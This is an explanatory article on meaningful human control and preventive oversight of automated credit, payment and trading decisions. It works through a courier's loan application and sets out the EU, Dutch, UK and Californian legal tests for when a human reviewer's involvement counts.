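# Meaningful human control and preventive oversight of automated financial decisions

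## What meaningful human control means for an automated financial decision

An automated system is under meaningful human control when it responds to the reasons of the people responsible for it and its actions can be traced to someone who understands the system and is accountable for it. Ethicists and diplomats developed the idea for weapons, and it is now relevant to finance, where software scores borrowers, holds or releases payments and sends orders to stock exchanges. An automated decision is a decision about a person, a payment or a trade that software makes, or settles in practice, from data. This includes a refusal that a bank employee signs after the score has already determined it.

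A self-employed courier might ask a bank for a loan to replace her van. Her credit record is short, so the bank's software also reads her account movements, tax filings and utility payments. In *Winning in the AI Era*, Malhotra (2026), the governor of the Reserve Bank of India, described such data as a way to reach borrowers with little financial history. A statistical model uses the data to estimate how likely she is to default, and the software then applies two cut-offs to the estimate. It approves applicants below the lower one, refuses those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a credit officer to decide. People chose the data, the model and the cut-offs, but the software decides every case outside the middle range, perhaps without anyone at the bank reading the file.

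A pension fund, for example, may want to sell two million shares in one company by the close of trading. A portfolio manager picks the shares and the quantity. A trader enters the order and chooses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones to move the price as little as possible. The software then sets the size, timing, price and trading venue of each small order, adjusting as the market moves. It may make several thousand of these decisions by the end of the afternoon, after the people made a handful in the morning.

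### From weapons to loans

*Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that campaigned from 2013 for human control over each individual attack by an autonomous weapon. Once switched on, such a weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. The campaign rested on the premises that no machine should apply force without any human control and that some forms of human control are worth very little. The standard illustration is a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding what is happening. A credit officer who clicks "confirm" under each refusal is in much the same position.

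Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that "meaningful human control" had become central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014 and still has no universally accepted definition. Its vagueness was part of the appeal. Abbink and colleagues point out that governments could discuss control without first agreeing on what makes a machine "autonomous".

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the account that most later writers build on, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They were thinking mainly of weapons but wrote that their ideas apply equally to automated decision-making based on machine learning. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of personal responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio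 and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and so arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

A system tracks a reason if a change in that reason would change the system's behaviour. One right answer proves little, because the system has to give the right answer across a broad range of cases that might have come up instead. The textbook failure is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but did so by responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

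The bank's reason for refusing the courier would be that she probably could not repay. The software should therefore be more likely to refuse her if her finances alone were weaker, and its decision should stay the same if only something irrelevant changed, such as the make of her phone. Malhotra warned that models trained on past lending may learn biases against certain places, occupations and communities. Such a model can predict defaults well on average and still judge this applicant on something irrelevant to whether she can repay.

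The definition leaves open what counts as irrelevant, which is a moral and legal question. It also leaves open whose reasons the system should track, as long as they are human. They may be a designer's or a legislator's, so a scoring system can satisfy the condition while overruling the credit officer who works with it. Tracking human reasons also does not guarantee decent conduct. A lender that deliberately built a model to find customers likely to run up penalty fees would have its system under control, and that control would make the lender more culpable.

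Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, stress the distinction between proximal reasons, which lie close to a single action, and distal reasons, which are the plans, values and duties behind it. In the share sale, the instruction "Sell two million shares by the close" is a proximal reason. The fund's distal reason is to get its pensioners a fair price, and it presumably does not want to set off a slump in the shares it is still selling. An algorithm can follow the instruction perfectly but defeat this purpose by continuing to sell after the buyers have gone.

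Tracing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, requires that a system's actions lead back to at least one person who helps design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and possible effects, and also that others may legitimately hold those effects against them. The name comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

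A bank can fail this condition without anyone behaving badly. Suppose the analysts who built the scoring model know that it was trained almost entirely on data from salaried employees and is unreliable for couriers, but assume the credit department will allow for that. The head of credit accepts responsibility for every refusal but believes the model works equally well for everybody. No single person both knows about the flaw and accepts responsibility for the refusals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. They insist that tracing, besides identifying someone to blame afterwards, puts people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome.

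### What the person at the desk needs

Tracking and tracing describe a whole arrangement of software and people, but they do not specify what the bank's credit officer needs to be effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derives from it four conditions that an effective overseer must meet.

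*Causal power* means that the officer can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. The officer's "refer for review" button is a pseudo-option if it sends the courier's application back through the same model with the same data. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see that something is wrong and what would put it right. For the loan, the officer's knowledge must include the courier's file, the main grounds for the score, and the model's poor performance on couriers.

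*Self-control* means that the officer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job the role exists for. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a reason to leave the system's score unchanged. Sterz and colleagues note that an officer who has to write a report after every override (replacing the system's output with a different decision) may also have a reason to do so.

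Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the first three conditions together, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. A bank therefore cannot make an officer responsible just by naming them if they lack the power or the information to change a decision. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken the second, third and fourth conditions even in a well-informed officer.

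### Before the harm or after it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary to reduce its risks. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Preventive oversight is the part of human oversight that can stop or change an automated decision before it causes harm. The officer prevents harm by spotting the error and approving the courier's loan before the refusal goes out. If the courier has to complain and the bank reverses the refusal a month later, the decision is corrected, but she has already lost a month's work. Paying her for that month would be compensation.

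Correction and compensation matter, and they are enough for some harms, but they work poorly for the share sale. Once another investor has bought the shares, the fund can usually get them back only by paying whatever the market price is by then.

Whether prevention is possible comes down to time. The intervention window is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. Measured from that first sign, a person can prevent the harm only if

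*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < intervention window.*

The detection stage ends when the person notices the sign, the decision stage when they have settled what to do, and the action stage when the system has carried out the instruction. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared the overseer of a fast machine to a driver who sees a wall and brakes, but whose car hits it before the brakes take hold.

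| Decision | Time until the harm is done | Can a person prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan decided over several days | Days, until the bank sends the refusal or pays out the money | Yes, if someone opens the file and has the power to change the result |
| Instant payment to a fraudster | Seconds, until the money reaches an account from which the fraudster can move it on | Only if software holds the payment first |
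| One small order within the share sale | A fraction of a second, until the exchange matches it with a buyer | No; only a limit set beforehand can |

Firms can change how long a person has to intervene. A bank that advertises loan decisions "in sixty seconds" has cut this window from days to a minute, while a payment company that holds suspicious transfers for an hour has created a window where there was none. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that what matters is whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. If a bank makes all its loan decisions at night and releases them after a review the next afternoon, the reviewer can still intervene in time.

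Whether a person has meaningful control also depends on what counts as the decision. No trader can intercept a single small order, but the whole sale runs for hours, and a trader who sees the price falling at eleven o'clock can stop most of the remaining shares from being sold.

A long review window does not help a reviewer who learns nothing during it. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand. His industrial example was a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Some harms in lending are also slow to appear. If the model lowers couriers' scores in general, each refusal looks plausible by itself, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares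 several thousand refusals. The officer handling the courier's application may have three days to review it and still see nothing on the screen that suggests a mistake.

### Where the person stands

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and acts. They use these descriptions loosely, and Baum and Laux make them more precise by asking what would happen if the person did nothing.

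A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot produce its decision without them. Baum and Laux call this a gate. The credit officer is a gate for the middle group of applicants, because none of them receives a loan or a refusal until the officer decides.

A person is *on the loop* if the system runs by default but the person can prevent, change or override what it does. This kind of control is a switch. The trader watching the share sale is on the loop, because the small orders keep going out unless the trader steps in. On a screen, a switch can look almost identical to a gate. "The loan goes ahead if you approve" is a gate, and "the loan goes ahead at five o'clock unless you object" is a switch. If the loan officer has gone home sick, the first loan is blocked but the second goes through.

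In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe a person as *in command* when they determine how the system works at a high level. The executive who sets the bank's cut-offs is in command, and so is the risk manager who caps how many shares an algorithm may sell in a minute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" in nearly the same sense, for a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Baum and Laux instead treat setting limits in advance as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, provided that the person keeps inspecting results and revising the limits. Their example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot intervene in time but can adjust beforehand how readily the brakes respond. Similarly, the risk manager cannot step in before each sale but can set the cap in advance.

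One person can hold several of these positions at once. The trader is in the loop for the sale as a whole, because it could not start without the trader's order, and on the loop for its thousands of parts.

The labels describe a person's position relative to the loop, but none of them settles whether control is meaningful. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues that putting someone in or on the loop does not make them effective, especially when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. The four conditions and the intervention window determine what the person can do from that position.

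Oversight can also apply either to individual decisions or to the system that produces them. In decision-level oversight, a person examines individual decisions before or after they take effect. The officer reading the courier's file and a complaints handler who reads it a month later are both doing this, but only the officer can prevent the refusal. In system-level oversight, people set, test, approve and monitor the rules, limits and model that produce all the decisions. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between real-time oversight, which halts or changes single outputs, and systemic oversight, which recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system. They add a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties.

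System-level oversight can also be preventive, but it mostly protects future applicants. An analyst who compares a year of refusals and finds that the model marks couriers down can have it rebuilt, but this doesn't help the couriers it has already refused. Both mistakes and corrections at this level affect more people. Swaminathan (2026), a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, observed in *AI in finance* that a weak judgement in one office used to affect a limited number of accounts, whereas a flawed model can affect millions of customers.

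### A demand on design

On 11 August 2026 Malhotra told a conference of bankers in Mumbai that meaningful human oversight must remain "a design principle, not an afterthought". He described it as the ability to explain a system's decisions, intervene in them and, where necessary, override them. He asked banks to preserve such oversight wherever an AI system's error could materially harm a customer or financial stability. He also told them that no bank may justify an outcome to its customers, its auditors or the central bank by saying that the model had decided it.

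The three abilities meet two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set. Explanation supports epistemic access, and intervention and override provide causal power. The other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, depend on workloads, training and pay, which a bank also has to design. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat such practices as something to design, along with the machine and its surroundings. They suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might stay under control if it had its own lane. Similarly, a bank could avoid using its scoring model on couriers until the model has been trained on enough data about them.

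Treating all this as a design requirement matters in practice because someone has to build the screen that shows the officer why the score is low, and the means for the officer's answer to replace the software's. When a bank buys its model from a supplier, the contract has to cover these things, and Malhotra listed a right to audit, a right to explanation and a credible exit plan. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that intervention should be an exception which leaves the system able to resume, unlike an emergency stop that ends the whole process. A trader who doubts the last ten minutes of the share sale may want to slow the algorithm or change its lowest price without abandoning a sale that the fund still needs. If the only control on the screen is "cancel all", the trader has to either abandon the sale or let the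 algorithm continue unchanged while the price moves.

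## When the law requires a human and what makes the involvement count

Malhotra was urging Indian banks to design for human oversight. Lenders in the European Union already have legal duties to do so, under three laws that apply in different circumstances. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, restricts decisions made without real human involvement. The second Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to ask for human involvement. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risk they pose, puts a duty on the company that builds a credit-scoring system. All three laws protect individuals, so they don't cover the pension fund's share sale, which falls under separate EU trading rules.

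### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically, which is roughly the courier's situation.

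The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that an infringement does not depend on anyone invoking the right. A bank that refuses applicants by software alone when no exception applies therefore breaks the law even if none of them complains.

There are three exceptions. A bank may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a national law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The CJEU held that these must include the same rights, as well as appropriate statistical methods and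 measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

A human can enter the process at two points, with different legal results. If a credit officer really decides the courier's application before the refusal goes out, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the software decides under one of the article's exceptions, the courier can ask for human intervention afterwards as a safeguard.

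### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from an agency. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the result to banks. In the case before the CJEU, a lender had turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

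If the CJEU had accepted that argument, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender, which would have, generally does not know how an agency calculates its scores. The court closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision.

The court reached that result in three steps. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating a probability. They found the calculation solely automated because it was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from her data. To assess the effects, they relied on the referring German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when it receives an insufficient score. If the lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score already affects the applicant significantly, and the agency has to comply with Article 22.

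The judges asked whether a machine had produced the score and then how much the outcome depended on it, not how carefully the bank's employees read their files. Putting an employee between the score and the refusal therefore does not take the score outside Article 22. A paper published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, draws the same conclusion for cases where a human makes the final decision but the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated value.

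The ruling's finding about "almost all cases" concerned only bad scores, and the judges set no percentage. It is therefore unclear whether a lender that approves a third of applicants with bad scores draws on them "strongly". The reasoning also dealt with three separate parties, whereas the courier's bank both runs the model and makes the decision. The gap that troubled the judges does not arise there, so it matters again whether the credit officer's part in the decision counts.

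Agencies also need an exception, but they have difficulty qualifying for one. An agency's contract is with the bank, not the applicant, and the German court had serious doubts about relying on the national scoring law, which regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

### What the applicant can find out

A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much information that is. The CJEU took up that question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), which lawyers usually call Dun & Bradstreet Austria after the agency involved.

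A telephone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the CJEU's press release. An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet infringed the GDPR by failing to explain the logic behind the check. The court enforcing the ruling did not know what Dun & Bradstreet had to do to comply.

Data Protection Hub, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, says that companies must explain the procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm. Most customers would learn nothing from a page of coefficients. The CJEU suggested that a company could show how far different personal data would have changed the result. The courier might learn, for example, that the software would have passed her to a credit officer if she had supplied two years of tax filings instead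 of one. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

*Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* (Digital Policy Alert) describes draft guidance that would require organisations to give two explanations. They would publish a general one, typically in a privacy statement, covering the decision logic, the kinds of data and the weight of each factor. On request, they would also give a personal one that connects the individual's data with the outcome.

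These duties do not ensure that the employee who confirms a refusal sees the explanation first. The applicant gets it by asking, usually after the refusal, and Article 15 does not oblige the bank to show it to the employee earlier. When the score comes from an agency, the employee may know less about it than an applicant who has since obtained an explanation. Even a conscientious employee would then not meet Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access.

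### The borrower's right to ask for a person

Article 18 of the European Union's second Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), lets a borrower obtain human intervention from the lender when a creditworthiness assessment involves the automated processing of personal data. This intervention consists of a clear explanation of the assessment, the chance for the borrower to express her view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. EU countries have had to apply the directive since 20 November 2026, the date Regulation Tomorrow reported in *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

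The directive's "involves" covers more than Article 22's "solely". If a credit officer reads the whole file, speaks to the applicant and treats the score as one consideration among several, the officer's decision falls outside Article 22 because a person took it. The score probably does too, because the officer did not rely on it heavily. The directive still applies because automated processing was part of the assessment, so a lender cannot avoid its duty under the directive by adding a human reviewer. Read literally, the directive would even cover an officer who uses a spreadsheet to calculate the ratio of debt to income. Recital 56, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2023), supports this broad reading because it states that consumers should have the right "whenever" the assessment involves automated processing.

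In other respects the right is narrow. The directive protects only consumers, meaning people who borrow for purposes outside their trade or profession. The courier wants a van for her deliveries, so she is probably not a consumer, although she would be one if she were borrowing for a new kitchen. She still has her rights under the GDPR, which apply whatever the loan is for.

The right also arises late, because the borrower has to request a review and can only do so once there is an assessment. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her without delay and, where applicable, inform her that the assessment was automated and that she has a right to human assessment. This notice makes her more likely to use the right, but it comes after the refusal. Under Recital 56, a review need not lead to a loan. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, considers the effectiveness of these guarantees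 debatable and thinks they may do little for consumers.

A right to request a review helps even less when the software wrongly approves someone. A borrower whose loan is too large has no reason to contest it when the money arrives, and the harm appears months later as missed payments. The directive addresses this by allowing the lender to provide credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. If the lender assesses her incorrectly, it cannot later cancel the agreement or change it to her disadvantage on that ground, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. This gives the lender its own reason to catch the mistake before signing.

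### A duty on the company that builds the system

The GDPR and the directive deal with decisions about individual people, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act deals with a product. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which makes Article 14 the most openly preventive of the three provisions.

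A provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Either way, Article 14 sets out what the person overseeing the system must be able to do:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in a particular case not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
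- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 adds a duty on the deployer, which must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

If the courier's bank bought its model from a supplier, the supplier could meet much of this through the design of the credit officer's screen. If the bank built the model itself, it would have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

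Article 14 still does not require anyone to look at the courier's file. A bank could comply with Article 14 and let the software decide most applications, as long as it also complied with Article 22 of the GDPR. The wording on automation bias is also weak, because an overseer can be well aware of the bias and still give in to it.

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The model that refuses the courier a loan is therefore high-risk, but a model that freezes her account on suspicion of fraud is not, even though the freeze might hurt her sooner by leaving her unable to pay for fuel the next morning. The GDPR has no exclusion for fraud detection. Its Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions, with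 suitable safeguards.

Credit-scoring companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to both the amended *Article 113* and the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), which records a vote of 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions.

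The amendment also loosened a general duty on organisations that supply or use AI. They previously had to ensure that their employees understood it sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. For a credit officer, the stricter competence requirement in Article 26 takes effect only in December 2027, with the other high-risk rules.

### What counts as involvement

Until then, much depends on how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulation does not define this threshold. Joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities state that an organisation cannot escape the rules by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than a token gesture.

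*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, goes into much more detail. The authority asks whether the reviewer can consider all the relevant factors, including ones that the software ignores. For example, an algorithm might flag an amount as fraud because it is so large, but a reviewer would see that a misplaced comma explains it. The authority warns that if the reviewer has no room for such judgements, the decision may still count as solely automated.

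Reviewers should also understand in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results. If one person cannot master both the subject and the software, the authority suggests using a team. It sets no minimum review time because the right amount depends on the decision, but it considers an intervention less meaningful when reviewers have less time, and it is wary of daily targets.

To assess a reviewer's authority, the Dutch regulator looks beyond the job description to what happens when the reviewer uses the power to disagree. It cites research on Polish employment offices, where staff could correct the profiles an algorithm gave to jobseekers but rarely did. The system recorded every change, and a trainer had warned staff that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves.

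The draft guidance is explicitly not a checklist. Respondents asked for clearer definitions and about the guidance's legal status, according to the replies collected in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The final version appeared on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

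Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act lists no other factors, but ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement and what does not. The Act also relaxes the prohibition on solely automated decisions. A British lender may now generally automate significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result, though stricter rules apply to sensitive data.

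California's privacy regulator has written the most compact test of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A human counts as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The rules cover lending, but much ordinary bank lending falls outside them because the state's privacy act exempts personal information that financial firms collect under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

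### A refusal confirmed in eight seconds

The Dutch and Californian texts both cover the reviewer's authority, competence and information, and whether the reviewer really considers the case. The Dutch text also covers time for the review. Suppose the courier's score is above the upper cut-off, so the system refuses her application. Her bank sends all such refusals to a clerk, who confirms hers after eight seconds.

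| Element | What it requires | The clerk's situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Power to change the result, and freedom to use it | A "refer" button, with a written justification to a manager each time |
| Competence | Ability to interpret the score and recognise where the model is weak | A morning's training on the screen, none on the model |
| Information | The applicant's circumstances, including those the software ignored | Her name, her score and a red bar |
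| Time | Enough for this kind of decision | Eight seconds |
| Real consideration | A judgement formed from the material | No sign of one |

The lack of information is almost enough to settle the matter, since the clerk would learn nothing new from looking at the red bar for longer. If the bank added the full file, the clerk would not have time to read it. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 33 words in eight seconds, less than a single page of the applicant's tax return.

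A quick review can still be meaningful. If the applicant were seventeen and the bank lent only to adults, a competent clerk could check the date of birth and properly confirm the refusal in eight seconds. But the courier's case requires a judgement about irregular income, which the clerk has not made.

On this evidence the refusal is solely automated, regardless of what the bank recorded. It could still be lawful if the bank can show that automating the decision was necessary for the contract. The bank would then have to tell the courier that the decision was automated and give her human intervention, a chance to put her view and a way to contest the result. A bank that believes its clerk decided will probably do none of this, so the clerk's presence could leave her worse off than if the bank had openly automated the decision.

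### The incentive to add a nominal human

Critics see this as a flaw in the rule itself. If the legal duties depend on the absence of a human, the easiest response is to add one. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people a year and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing every refusal would take 5,000 hours. If the bank automated openly and one applicant in fifty asked for a review, those reviews would take 100 hours. Having a clerk spend eight seconds on each refusal would take about 22 hours.

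There is evidence that organisations use people in this way. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a study of workers who checked posts that an algorithm had flagged on a large social network. They typically had a few seconds for each post, and the researcher concluded that they were employed partly to suggest human agency where there was very little. The authority also cites the researchers Ben Green and Ben Wagner, who warn that organisations can blame such workers for harm caused by poor design or by the choice to use the algorithm.

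Courts and regulators decide whether human involvement counts partly by looking at what the person did. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, called for this in its comments to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, arguing that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough. According to the Dutch authority, an Austrian administrative court has held that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. If the eight-second review does not count, the bank must still give the courier the safeguards, even though it has spent 22 hours on reviews.

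The law can also make the duty apply whether or not a human takes part. The SCHUFA judgment does this for agencies whose scores lenders follow. The Consumer Credit Directive does it by covering credit assessments that merely involve automated processing, and Article 14 of the AI Act does it by applying according to the system's purpose. For a bank with its own model, these rules are harder to evade than Article 22 of the GDPR. California instead narrowed its rules during drafting. An earlier version also covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions, but the final rules cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces them, so more depends on whether the human's involvement counts.

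A test of substance is difficult to enforce because outsiders rarely see how a reviewer works. The GDPR helps by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has applied this requirement to the national tax office, the Belastingdienst, which uses software to select people for checks. The tax office acknowledged the regulator's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the office had not yet been able to show that it did. The regulator asked it for a plan to test its selection tools by 1 December 2025.

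A bank would need similar proof, but the most obvious statistic, how often staff override the software, is ambiguous. A clerk who never overrides it may be inattentive, or the model may be right about everyone in the queue. The Dutch authority therefore treats the override rate only as a starting point. It suggests that organisations also add deliberately misleading data or wrong outputs to the queue and check whether the reviewers catch them.

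## How a person reviews a single credit decision

The eight-second clerk has no say in how the job is designed. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examined how lenders divide the work between software and people for German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The researchers held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The other nine included debt advisers, lawyers and people from SCHUFA and the financial regulator, BaFin. From these accounts, the researchers built an architecture model, a map of the people, systems and data flows behind a loan decision, and corrected it after each round of evidence. They then used the map to look for political, economic, social, technical and legal factors that affect how much a reviewer can do.

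The researchers found that several people each controlled a small part of the process and nobody saw all of it. They had expected to find one person working with one machine. The study is based on experts' accounts of their own work. The researchers did not measure how often reviewers were right, and they warn that other banks may work differently.

### From the application form to the complaint

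Suppose the courier wants to borrow €12,000 for a new kitchen, so this time she is a consumer. She left a salaried job at a parcel company thirteen months ago to work for herself. The table follows her application through the process the researchers describe in the paper and in a longer German report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025).

| Step | What a person sees | What that person may change | Who sets the limits |
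| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data entry | The courier, perhaps with an adviser, sees a form with fixed fields | The entries, but not the fields | The bank, through the form |
| External score | The bank receives a score, usually from SCHUFA | Nothing at the bank; the courier can dispute wrong data with the agency | The agency |
| Internal rating | Software rates her income, spending and account history; nobody has to look | Nothing in her case | Managers and IT staff |
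| Policy rules | Managers see the rules, not her file | The rules for all applicants | Managers, within the law |
| Recommendation | The adviser sees a green, yellow or red light | Nothing | Managers, through the rules |
| Front-desk adviser | The light and whatever the courier explains; the score only on request | Wrong entries; in rare cases, the route the application takes | Managers |
| Risk analyst | The rating and all the other information the bank holds | The result, if the light is yellow | The bank's lending policy and its regulators |
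| Final decision | The courier sees an approval or a refusal, with reasons that vary by bank | She can accept the offer or ask for a review | The bank |
| Complaint | A reviewer sees the file and hears her view | The assessment and the decision | The Consumer Credit Directive and the bank |

According to the interviewees, the system behind the light uses if-then rules, unlike the scoring model in the earlier examples, which uses machine learning. Managers choose the rules, so they have settled most outcomes before the courier applies. A green light normally leads to a loan and a red one to a refusal, and the adviser has no real discretion in either case. Nobody looks at a red case again unless the adviser spots something exceptional or the customer expressly asks. If the light is yellow, the adviser can add a recommendation, but the analyst does not have to follow it.

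A credit-risk expert told the researchers that, whatever the rating, "people make the decisions". This describes the analyst's job reasonably well but the adviser's job poorly, at least in the red and green cases.

Even so, an adviser can matter a lot to an individual applicant. Interviewees named input errors as a common obstacle to getting a loan, and advisers help people avoid them. Occasionally, an adviser can also take an application out of the automated process. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. He had not thought it possible until a colleague found their situation reasonable and told him to process everything manually.

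The courier may never meet an adviser. Online forms often have no free-text field, so an applicant with unusual circumstances has nowhere to describe them. Züger and colleagues worry that further automation would leave applicants as the only people checking what goes into the system, even though they know the least about how it works.

### What the reviewer is there to do

A bank can have many reasons for including a person in this process, and some have little to do with better decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human, and one person often fills several of them.

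Four of the roles can prevent harm to the courier. In a *corrective* role, a person changes a wrong result. The result may be wrong because of a factual error, such as a repaid debt that still counts as open, because a sound general rule does not fit the applicant, or because of a bias against a whole group. In a *resilience* role, a person takes over or stops the system when it breaks down. In a *friction* role, a person slows the process, which widens the intervention window. In an *interface* role, a person mediates between the applicant and the software, as the adviser does when correcting an entry.

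Human review can reduce errors but still leave many. Crootof and colleagues cite a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of human review.

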